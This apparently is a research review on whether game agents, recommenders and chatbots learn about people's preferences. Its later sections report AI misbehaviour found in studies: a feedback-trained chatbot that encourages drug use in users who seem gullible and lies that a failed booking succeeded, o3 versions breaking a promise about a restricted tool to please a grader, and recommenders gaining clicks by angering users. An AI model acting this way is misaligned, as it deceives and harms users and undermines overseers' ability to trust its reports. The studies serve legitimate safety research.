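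Two studies from the University of California, Los Angeles, come closer to testing for social knowledge. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of agents to coordinate within a short time window. The agents learned to wait for a distant partner, and information about the partner became more prominent in their networks. Disrupting the units that encode an agent's own decisions to "hold" or "proceed" impaired cooperation, but this test doesn't isolate the agent's knowledge of its partner.

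UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes the other study, in which researchers looked for patterns of activity that two interacting agents shared. These patterns partly reflected each agent's representation of what the other was doing, and disrupting them substantially reduced the agents' social behaviour. This is a causal test of shared social information, but that information was about the other agent's actions, and the researchers did not separate out that agent's goals.

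### Language models facing hidden opponents

Language models have already learned about people from text, so experiments on them don't test whether an agent would learn about people from an unaligned objective alone. They do allow a closer look at the gap between having information and using it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss) play games with hidden information. They trained linear probes to recover facts such as the opponent's strategy, its secret card or which player was an impostor, and also asked the models directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four out of five cases.

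A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, so they trained an equally simple predictor on the information in the prompt as a baseline. The baseline did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. It stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the model must have computed something that the baseline couldn't. In the hardest version, the types differed in their payoffs, which are the closest thing in these games to preferences. The models' internal estimates became less accurate as the inference required more steps.

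The models also made poor use of the information they encoded. Changing their activations to represent a different belief about the game shifted their actions only weakly. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that playing optimally on the decoded information would have earned the models more in about 95% of games. A probe can therefore decode much more information than a system will act on. By contrast, in *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) systematically shifted a model's choices by altering activations associated with its expectations of others. The directions for those expectations were partly distinct from the ones for the model's own behaviour.

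Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found a different bottleneck in GPT-5.4, a stronger model from OpenAI. It played a hide-and-seek game with two choices per round against programs whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. When they told GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed, its agreement with the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. When it had to infer those beliefs from past moves, its estimates had more than twice the average squared error of a constant guess. Sobotka and colleagues had also put beliefs into the prompt, but this didn't consistently raise payoffs. The results may differ because of the models, the games or how much room the models had to reason, since Sobotka's team asked for only a single letter in some of its games. Inferring what is in another player's mind and acting on it are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the other.

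*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying preferences. Pairs of language-model agents negotiated over five issues, and each agent had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it. Afterwards, the researchers asked each agent which issue mattered most to its partner. The agents named the right issue 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

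Some of that success came from projection. The researchers showed the same transcript twice to a model that had not taken part in the negotiation, giving it a different points table each time. When its table matched the partner's, it identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time. When its table was the reverse, this fell to 51.6%, although the evidence about the partner hadn't changed. Verbal answers may understate what the models represent internally, as they did in most of Sobotka's games. But the deals also suggest that the agents had a poor grasp of their partners' priorities. The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of negotiations but on average gave up 20.5% of the combined value available to the two sides. One issue in each negotiation had an outcome that was best for both, and 76.6% of deals missed it. A deal chosen at random from those acceptable to both sides would have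 missed it about as often.

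## Games: when agents win without a model of people and when they fail

The negotiating agents could both have gained from knowing each other's priorities, because their interests partly overlapped. In games where one player can gain only what the other loses, an agent can protect itself without knowing anything about its opponent.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose an agent picks apples from two trees, and a guard can watch only one tree at a time. The large tree yields 3 apples and the small one yields 1, but the agent gets nothing from a tree the guard is watching. The guard loses every apple the agent takes, so the game is zero-sum, meaning the players' gains and losses always cancel out.

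| Apples for the agent | Guard watches the large tree | Guard watches the small tree |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to the large tree | 0 | 3 |
| Agent goes to the small tree | 1 | 0 |

If the agent always went to the same tree, the guard could watch that one. Suppose it chooses at random instead, going to the large tree a quarter of the time. If the guard watches the large tree, the agent averages ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75 apples. If the guard watches the small tree, it averages ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 0 = 0.75. The agent gets the same average whichever tree the guard watches, so its average doesn't depend on whether the guard wants to protect the apples, avoid a long walk or rest.

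The agent can't guarantee itself more than this, because a guard who watches the large tree three-quarters of the time holds every possible strategy to 0.75. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has such a value, v:

max over p of min over q of E[payoff] = min over q of max over p of E[payoff] = v

The agent's strategy is p and the opponent's is q, and either may involve chance. The left side is the highest average payoff the agent can guarantee, and the middle is the lowest average payoff to which the opponent can hold it. A strategy that secures v is an equilibrium strategy, and the agent can work it out from the rules and payoffs alone. If securing v is enough, all opponents are control-equivalent, because one strategy secures at least v against all of them.

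In such a game, the first two steps of the original argument hold. The guard affects the agent's reward, and what the guard does may well depend on what the guard prefers. Step 3 fails because the agent can secure the value of the game without a model of those preferences. But a model could raise its score. Against a guard who always watches the small tree, the equilibrium strategy still averages 0.75 apples, while an agent that learned this habit would get 3 apples every time.

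### Go, poker and weak opponents

Self-play can find equilibrium strategies without learning from human games. In one method, regret matching, the agent keeps a running total for each action, which tracks how much better that action would have done than the agent's current strategy. The agent then chooses each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. Suppose the apple picker starts by choosing trees at random and the guard watches the small one. The large tree would have given 3 apples against an average of 1.5, so its total rises to 1.5, while the small tree's falls to −1.5. The picker now goes to the large tree. The guard learns in the same way and starts to watch that tree, so the small tree's total begins to rise. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies over time approach an equilibrium.

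*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) attributes the success of self-play in chess, Go and two-player poker to this property. The programs improved by finding and correcting weaknesses in their own play, and didn't need a model of what human players wanted or what mistakes they tended to make.

A program that ignores its opponent's weaknesses gives up more in some games than in others, depending on the scoring. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so a program that already beats every human loses almost nothing. In poker, the size of the win matters. An equilibrium strategy profits from some mistakes, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand, but it doesn't adjust to profit from them more. Against someone who folds far too often, it keeps bluffing at its usual rate,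 while a player who noticed the habit would bluff much more.

Rock, paper, scissors shows the loss most clearly. Choosing each move a third of the time guarantees an average of zero, but it earns only zero even against someone who always plays rock. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had older open-weight language models play 100 rounds against opponents that never changed their move. One of them, Llama 2 70B, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet it earned 0.97 points per round less than the best reply would have. Acting on its own predictions would have cut that loss to about 0.05.

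### When players need each other

An agent can work out the minimum score it can guarantee itself in any game, but when players need to cooperate, that minimum may be very low. Suppose a delivery robot and a pedestrian meet on a narrow pavement and each steps to one side. They both score 1 if they get past each other and 0 if they don't. The robot can get past half the time by choosing a side at random, whatever the pedestrian does, but it can't guarantee more. If it knew that everyone in the town keeps left, it would get past every time. The robot and the pedestrian want the same thing, but the robot doesn't know the local convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that people happen to have settled on.

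A person's mistakes can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an agent expects a person to play perfectly. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points, and the person's mistake gives it 7. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points, and the person's mistake leaves both players with 1, the worst possible result.

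### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Researchers have used Diplomacy, a board game about controlling a map of Europe, to test both kinds of situation. Players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and communicate only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that Facebook's AI researchers trained for this version entirely by self-play. They first tested it in a two-player variant, France against Austria, where the minimax theorem applies. Several of the variant's top players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA still averaged 87% of the available score over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side.

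But DORA had only approximated an equilibrium, so it didn't have the theorem's guarantee. When the researchers trained another program specifically to beat it, that program won up to 90.5% of their games, even though self-play had made DORA better than the best human players.

The full game has seven players and a fixed total score, but any two players can gain together at the others' expense. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. For example, one player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. So two players who want the same attack can fail because each expected the other to lead it.

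One DORA agent played against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games. It averaged 11.0%, below the 14.3% that seven equal players would each average. A single SearchBot playing against six DORAs averaged only 1.1%. Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates human play, DORA averaged 22.8%.

Another test suggests that DORA did badly among SearchBots because it was unfamiliar with their conventions, not because it was a weak player. The researchers trained a second DORA by the same method from a different random start, then placed one copy of each among six copies of the other. The lone copies averaged 7.5% and 3.2%. Each run had apparently settled on its own conventions, so DORA was as unfamiliar with the second version's play as with human-like play.

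### Anchoring an agent to human play

The successor to DORA, Diplodocus, still learned by self-play, but its training kept it close to the way people play. The researchers first trained a network to imitate human games. They then had each simulated player maximise

expected score − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's policy and τ is the human imitation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ:

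D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

λ sets how much a departure from human play reduces the total. Suppose people choose one order half the time and another 1% of the time. An agent that always gives the common order has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, and one that always gives the rare order has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. If λ is 0.1, the rare order is worth choosing only if its expected score is at least 0.39 higher than the common order's, which is a large difference when the maximum score is 1. If λ is 0.0001, a difference of 0.0004 is enough. In play, Diplodocus assumed that the other players' λ varied between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, it used 0.0001 for itself, so it expected others to play much as people do while it mostly pursued its own score.

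In 2022, the researchers entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Training | Average score over 50 games | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, anchored more closely to human play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, anchored more loosely | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
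| BRBot | Best response to the human imitation | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ± figures are standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much harder to explain by chance. Three expert players judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

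### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues had found a similar problem in *Overcooked-AI*, a fully cooperative game that they built and Mon-Williams and colleagues later used. Two cooks fill pots with onions, and both score 20 points per soup. For each of five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to imitate human play. One network served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human player in tests.

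Agents trained by self-play did very well with their own copies but much worse with the stand-in. They often did worse than a simple imitation of human play. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the stand-in. In one ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and kept bumping into partners who went the other way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots, and waited for soup from it while their partner filled the other.

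The agents then played with 60 real people. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agents. It scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best self-play agent in the other two. The advantage was smaller than with the stand-in, probably because real people learned to work around an agent's habits. The overall result excludes games that people spent mainly getting in the agent's way to see what would happen. With those games included, the advantage over simple self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

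Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with the imitation of human play helped only because the imitation was erratic and so prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might do better if an agent had to practise in many different kitchens.

### Training for people without human data

Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gave strong evidence that variety among training partners can replace human data. The researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. The partners differed in their conventions because they were trained separately, and in skill because they were saved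 at different stages.

In a study with 114 people, the new agent delivered significantly more soup than agents trained by self-play or with a human model, and people preferred it to both. It had never seen a person play, yet in kitchens with two pots it split its use of them about 55 to 45, close to people's 57 to 43. The other agents strongly favoured one pot.

The agent needed practice with incompetent partners. When the researchers removed the untrained and half-trained partners, its average with a simulated human fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. People who are new to a game make mistakes that an expert copy of the agent never would.

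The comparison may be a little unfair to human models, since the researchers recorded only five games per kitchen and trained their human model on half of that data. The 2019 study split about 16 games per kitchen the same way. Even so, the result refutes the idea that an agent must learn from people to work well with them. The agent needed to be able to adjust to whoever it met, and it could learn this from artificial partners.

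Later studies with people suggest that varied training helps. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practice with varied, imperfect partners also helped agents coordinate with 40 human players. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens, as Carroll's team had proposed for kitchens. In games with 73 people in two kitchens, their agent scored higher than five earlier kinds of agent, including Fictitious Co-Play, even though four of those five had trained in the same two kitchens and theirs had trained in neither.

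### Where variety isn't enough

In harder games, a collection of self-play partners may not include the conventions that matter. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on six kitchens from *Overcooked V2*, a more demanding version of the game. Agents trained by self-play averaged 171 with their own copies and −17 with agents from other runs of the same method. Fictitious Co-Play did only slightly better with agents from other runs, averaging 16.

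The researchers then gave language models a description of each game and two hours to write a program that would cooperate with partners it had never met. The models could test a program with copies of itself or with partners they wrote, but they couldn't see programs from other attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that averaged 179 with their own copies and 170 with programs from its other, independent attempts. It probably hadn't memorised solutions, because it couldn't name the six kitchens or describe their difficulties when asked.

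These models had already learned a great deal from human writing, which may make it easier for separate programs to settle on the same obvious choices. Chirra and colleagues leave open how much that knowledge contributed.

The researchers also tested the programs on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Regular players agree in advance on what each kind of hint means. Paired with a program that follows one such set of conventions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and a leading method based on self-play averaged 5.2. When the researchers gave Fable a written description of the conventions, its average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the partner program scored with a copy of itself. All the partners in these tests were programs, although some had learned from human games.

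Whether an agent can do well while ignoring people thus depends mainly on the structure of the game. An agent can safely ignore how people behave when it faces a single opponent whose interests are strictly opposed to its own, though it may miss easy gains. When success depends on shared conventions, an agent that ignores people can lose most of the available score. Practice with many kinds of partner can sometimes prevent this loss, but only if at least one of them behaves enough like the people the agent will meet.

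### Preferences or habits of play

Most of these successes required knowledge of how people play, which is different from what they want. In Diplomacy and the original *Overcooked-AI*, the rules fix a shared measure of success, and the agents' designers assumed that people would pursue it. The imitation networks map a situation directly to a likely action, so their training doesn't require them to represent what people want. Diplodocus treats other players as seeking a high score, but its designers built in that assumption. These results support the objection that an agent can predict people by learning their policies.

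People sometimes want something other than a high score, and Fictitious Co-Play can then fail badly. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, designed a kitchen where cooks could make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes were further away, so onion soup was more efficient, and every self-play partner learned to make only onion soup. An agent trained with those partners ignored another cook's preference for tomatoes and spoiled the soup by adding onions.

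Their solution was to give some of the training partners hidden rewards of their own,

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

where each φ records an event, such as picking up a tomato, and each w is a randomly chosen weight. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch them even when onions would earn more points. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the resulting agent averaged 277.9 points, compared with 15.6 for Fictitious Co-Play. With real people, it correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot of tomatoes 1.41 times per game on average, and the other agents never did. It also did about as well as the others with people who preferred onions.

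This is the best evidence among these games that an agent can learn to accommodate differences in what people want. But it could have done so by learning to carry tomatoes when its partner does. The agent also cooperated very well with the scripted partner, which followed a rule and had no reward. Yu and colleagues also prove that every fixed policy a person might follow has some hidden reward that can account for it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a hidden reward that reproduces someone's behaviour need not be what that person wants.

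The internal activations of Zhang and colleagues' agent contained information about its partner's next movement and skill level, which is some evidence that successful partners represent facts about behaviour and ability. The researchers had also trained the agent to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, so that information may not have come from the reward for soup alone.

Swapping the tomatoes and onions in the tomato kitchen after the agent had watched its partner for a while could help separate the two explanations. A partner who wanted tomato soup would walk to the tomatoes' new place, while one who was merely used to the old corner would go there and come back with onions. An agent that had learned only where its partner usually went would expect both to go to the old corner.

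## Systems rewarded for human reactions: what they learn about people

The kitchen agents earned reward for soup, so a partner's wishes affected their reward only when those wishes affected the soup. Other systems earn reward directly from human reactions. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos in someone's feed, may earn a point for every click, and a chatbot may earn one for every thumbs-up. These objectives are still unaligned, since people click on things they would rather not have seen. But they are the most favourable case for the claim, because they guarantee the first step of the original argument, that people affect the reward.

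### Interests worth knowing and opinions worth changing

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues analyse a recommender that picks a series of posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts may change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on.

Suppose half of a recommender's users prefer gardening and half prefer football, and each user clicks on 60% of posts about their favourite topic and 20% of posts about the other. Without information about a user's favourite topic, the recommender gets an average of 4 clicks per ten posts, but it gets 6 if it can identify that topic and show only posts about it. A recommender rewarded for clicks therefore gets more reward if it learns users' interests.

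Now suppose a calm user clicks on 30% of political posts, an angry user clicks on 80%, and seeing one inflammatory political post makes a calm user angry. If the recommender shows that post first and then nine more political posts, the expected total is 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5 clicks, more than it can get from gardening or football. The recommender can therefore also gain clicks by changing the user's state of mind.

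Everitt and colleagues call this second kind of incentive an instrumental control incentive. It exists for a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

E[ U with X set as decision d would set it ] ≠ E[ U ]

where U is the reward and everything except X stays as it was. In other words, some choice of posts would change the expected number of clicks purely through its effect on the user's opinions. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path

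decision → X → reward

The opinions a user has after reading the posts are on such a path, but the opinions they arrived with are not, because the posts come too late to affect them. The recommender can gain by knowing those earlier opinions but can't control them. As with the test for the value of information, the path shows only that an incentive is possible. If angry users clicked on 60% of political posts instead of 80%, provoking them would yield 5.7 clicks, and the recommender would get more by staying with gardening posts.

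One proposed solution is to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model would predict whether the user would click on each post if earlier posts had not affected them. In the example, it would give each political post 0.3, for a total of 3, so the recommender would gain nothing by making the user angry. It would still have an incentive to learn the user's interests. But because the reward is still based on clicks, this removes the incentive to change people without adding one to learn what they would want on reflection.

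### What Twitter amplified and what its users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between what Twitter (now X) users engaged with and what they wanted to see. The platform ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with each one, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

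In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding the page while it did so. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. They judged each tweet's tone and politics, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

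The results below are in standard deviations and compare Twitter's ranking with the most recent tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
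| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, then, it raised engagement while showing people more of what they said they didn't want. For tweets in general, though, it matched their stated wishes slightly better than showing the newest ones.

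These results fit a system that has learned what affects engagement. Learning what people say they want would improve such a system's performance only if it helped to predict engagement, and the system could then use that information against their wishes. If people tend to reply to tweets they wish they hadn't seen, information about what they dislike is a reason to show them more of it. Milli and colleagues compared only what the ranking selected, so their study doesn't show whether Twitter's networks contained such information. It also doesn't show that the system tried to change anyone's opinions. The system scored tweets by the engagement each would get, and the effect on readers' feelings could be a by-product.

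The researchers also tried ranking tweets by stated wishes, picking the ten that each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A system rewarded for stated wishes would therefore have had reason to learn that people dislike hearing their own side criticised, though some of them might, on reflection, want to hear the criticism. The feed may also have lacked civil disagreement that readers would have welcomed, because it drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement.

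The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It recorded their reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. When OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled the tweets' tone and politics, the results were similar, so participants' own biases probably don't explain those findings.

### Finding the two users in a hundred who can be manipulated

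A ranking system can learn a great deal about one person from years of clicks, while a chatbot may have only a few sentences to go on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a few sentences can be enough. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A copy of the same model supplied the ratings in all but one of the settings, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After each round, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

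In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about something they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing. At first, all of them rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage them, although this went directly against its safety training.

The researchers then changed most of the users to prefer sound advice over flattery. Only a small minority still rewarded encouragement, and the background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and give the rest appropriate advice. For one pair of almost identical users, changing the description of the user's character was enough to change the advice. The effect also appeared when the background text set the minority apart by something other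 than a hint of gullibility.

Suppose a reply earns 1 point if it is the kind the user rewards and 0 otherwise. Giving everyone sound advice then earns an average of 0.98 points per conversation, while tailoring replies to the two groups of users earns 1, so knowing a user's type adds only 0.02 points.

The chatbot learned to obtain this small gain anyway, which weakens the argument that an agent will miss knowledge that seldom matters. Two things probably made this easier. The chatbot could change its replies to the minority without changing its replies to anyone else, so ratings from the other 98% did not discourage the change. It had also learned to recognise different kinds of people from its original training text, so feedback only had to connect that knowledge to the reward. An agent that began by collecting apples would have had to acquire the knowledge as well.

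The experiment is the clearest case here of a system learning individual differences because doing so increased its reward. The differences it learned were in how users react to encouragement. A gullible user and an independent one might both, on reflection, want to stay off drugs, but the chatbot's reward encouraged it to treat them differently and gave it no incentive to learn that shared preference.

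In another setting, the chatbot exploited the fact that no user could see the booking tool's errors. When people asked it to book a ticket and the tool returned an error, they disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. The lies stopped when the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then learned to avoid bad ratings by talking people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

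Williams and colleagues also had a version of the therapist write out its reasoning before it replied. The therapist almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the user's description made that very hard to defend. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. If it does, training on human reactions may not only fail to teach a model what people want but also distort whatever it already knew about that.

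All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The results show what a chatbot can learn in training from users who reward bad advice, but not how many real people would reward it.

### From the user to the grader

Companies have usually trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that the model generally has no information about which annotator will rate a reply, so it can't learn to exploit one person's weaknesses. It can learn only what works on annotators on average, so it has no reason to learn about individuals.

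Much of the training of recent models goes a step further and replaces the person with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output, for instance by running tests on its code. A grader of this kind has no wishes of its own. Its designers choose what it rewards in the hope that this will match what they or the users want. The chain is then

people's wishes → what the grader rewards → reward

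so, by the graphical test from *Agent Incentives*, people's wishes help the model only as a clue to what the grader rewards.

As long as the grader rewards what people want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that serves people. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed their grader rewarded, in order to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

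They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a repeated operation in the programming language Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents had these preferences the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

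grader gap = rate(grader favours f, others oppose it) − rate(grader opposes f, others favour it)

where f is a feature such as list comprehensions, and the rate is how often the model's code uses f instead of the alternative. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the first uses them 30% of the time and the second 70%, the gap is −40, and the model is siding with the users. Using two copies guards against a simpler explanation, that reading about list comprehensions makes a model write more of them.

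The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

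The same thing happened when honesty was at stake. In one test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, give the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task |
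|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was trained on any documents, so the 9% is more striking. This version became honest when it took the grader to reward honesty, even though its documents described developers who wanted the opposite.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the favoured authority every time. They also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

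These experiments measure how much weight a model gives to the grader. They provide little evidence of how much the model had learned about its real grader, because the researchers supplied the information about what the grader rewards, and all of it was false. Other evidence suggests that the o3 versions looked for such information themselves. One late version was asked for a random odd number and answered 4 after receiving a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

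The trend may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or OpenAI's run may have been unusual.

### Why varied training may favour learning about the grader

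A model can score well without representing its grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. The agent exploited its reward but had no concept of a reward or of anyone who had set it. This is another form of the second objection to the claim, because a habit that scores well can substitute for knowledge about whoever awards the score.

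Habits of this kind tend to work in only one place, though. Suppose a model could pass its tests either with a trick specific to each kind of task or by working out what the grader is likely to reward. Both succeed equally often, but each trick starts with a weight of 64 and working out what the grader rewards starts with a weight of 1, so each trick is 64 times as likely. A strategy's weight doubles with every 100 tasks on which it could have been used, and training lasts for 1,000 tasks. With only one kind of task, both weights double ten times and the trick stays 64 times as likely. With ten equally common kinds, each trick applies to only 100 tasks, so its weight doubles once, to 128. Working out what the grader rewards applies to all 1,000, so its weight doubles ten times, to 1,024. It ends up eight times as likely as any one trick, with the same amount of training.

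The example is invented and much simpler than real training, but *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate after training even when it was very unlikely at the start. It is still a hypothesis that real training works this way. Most such arguments have been qualitative so far. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test them with a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

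In the kitchen games, practice with many partners taught agents to adjust to whoever they met, because the partners differed in ways that affected the cooking. But when training varies the tasks and one type of grader scores them all, the tasks have that type of grader in common. Variety then pushes the model to learn about the grader, and it learns about users only where their wishes affect the score.

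### Whose preferences, and which kind

Each of these systems had reason to learn about whoever or whatever produced its signal, at the moment it was produced. For Twitter's ranking, the signal was the behaviour of a reader in the middle of scrolling, and her stated wish to see fewer political attacks mattered only if it helped predict what she would do next. For the chatbot, it was a user's rating after one or two messages. The user who believed he had a ticket to New York would presumably have rated the conversation differently once he was at the airport. For the later versions of o3, the signal came from an automated grader, which has no preferences, and the wishes of users and developers were useful only as clues to the grader's criteria.

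The reward leaves out people who produce no signal. The target of a hostile tweet may care about it far more than the reader who replies to it, but the ranking system earns no extra reward by learning this unless the target's engagement also counts. Designers can bring some of the missing wishes into the reward by asking different people, or by asking the same people later. If they had asked the traveller for his rating after the flight, learning whether he wanted a real ticket or just good news would have helped the chatbot earn a good rating.

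## Language models, and using what a model knows about people as a reward

The chatbot got no reward for learning that people want real tickets, but the model underneath it was probably trained on many complaints from stranded travellers before anyone rated its replies. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This objective is unaligned because it scores the model only on how probable it made each actual next token, whether the sentence is kind or cruel.

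### Why predicting text teaches a model about preferences

Suppose a restaurant review reads "The waiter forgot our order twice, so we didn't leave a", and the next word is "tip". Training reduces the model's loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model with no information about what annoys diners might give "tip" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61, while a model with that information might give it 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The same kind of knowledge also lowers the loss on other reviews, advice columns, love letters and political arguments.

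This supports the original claim's conclusion but not the argument for it. During this training the model doesn't act among people, and nobody in the text can help it, obstruct it or switch it off. It learns about preferences because they are in the data it has to predict, as Wentworth described in 2020.

The route also avoids the first objection, because a text predictor benefits from learning any wish that people write about, whereas a delivery robot needs to learn only the wishes that change its best action. The neighbour who is too frightened to complain about the fence may still describe the problem in an online forum. People also write about what they regret and what they wish they had known, so text contains some evidence of considered preferences, which clicks rarely provide.

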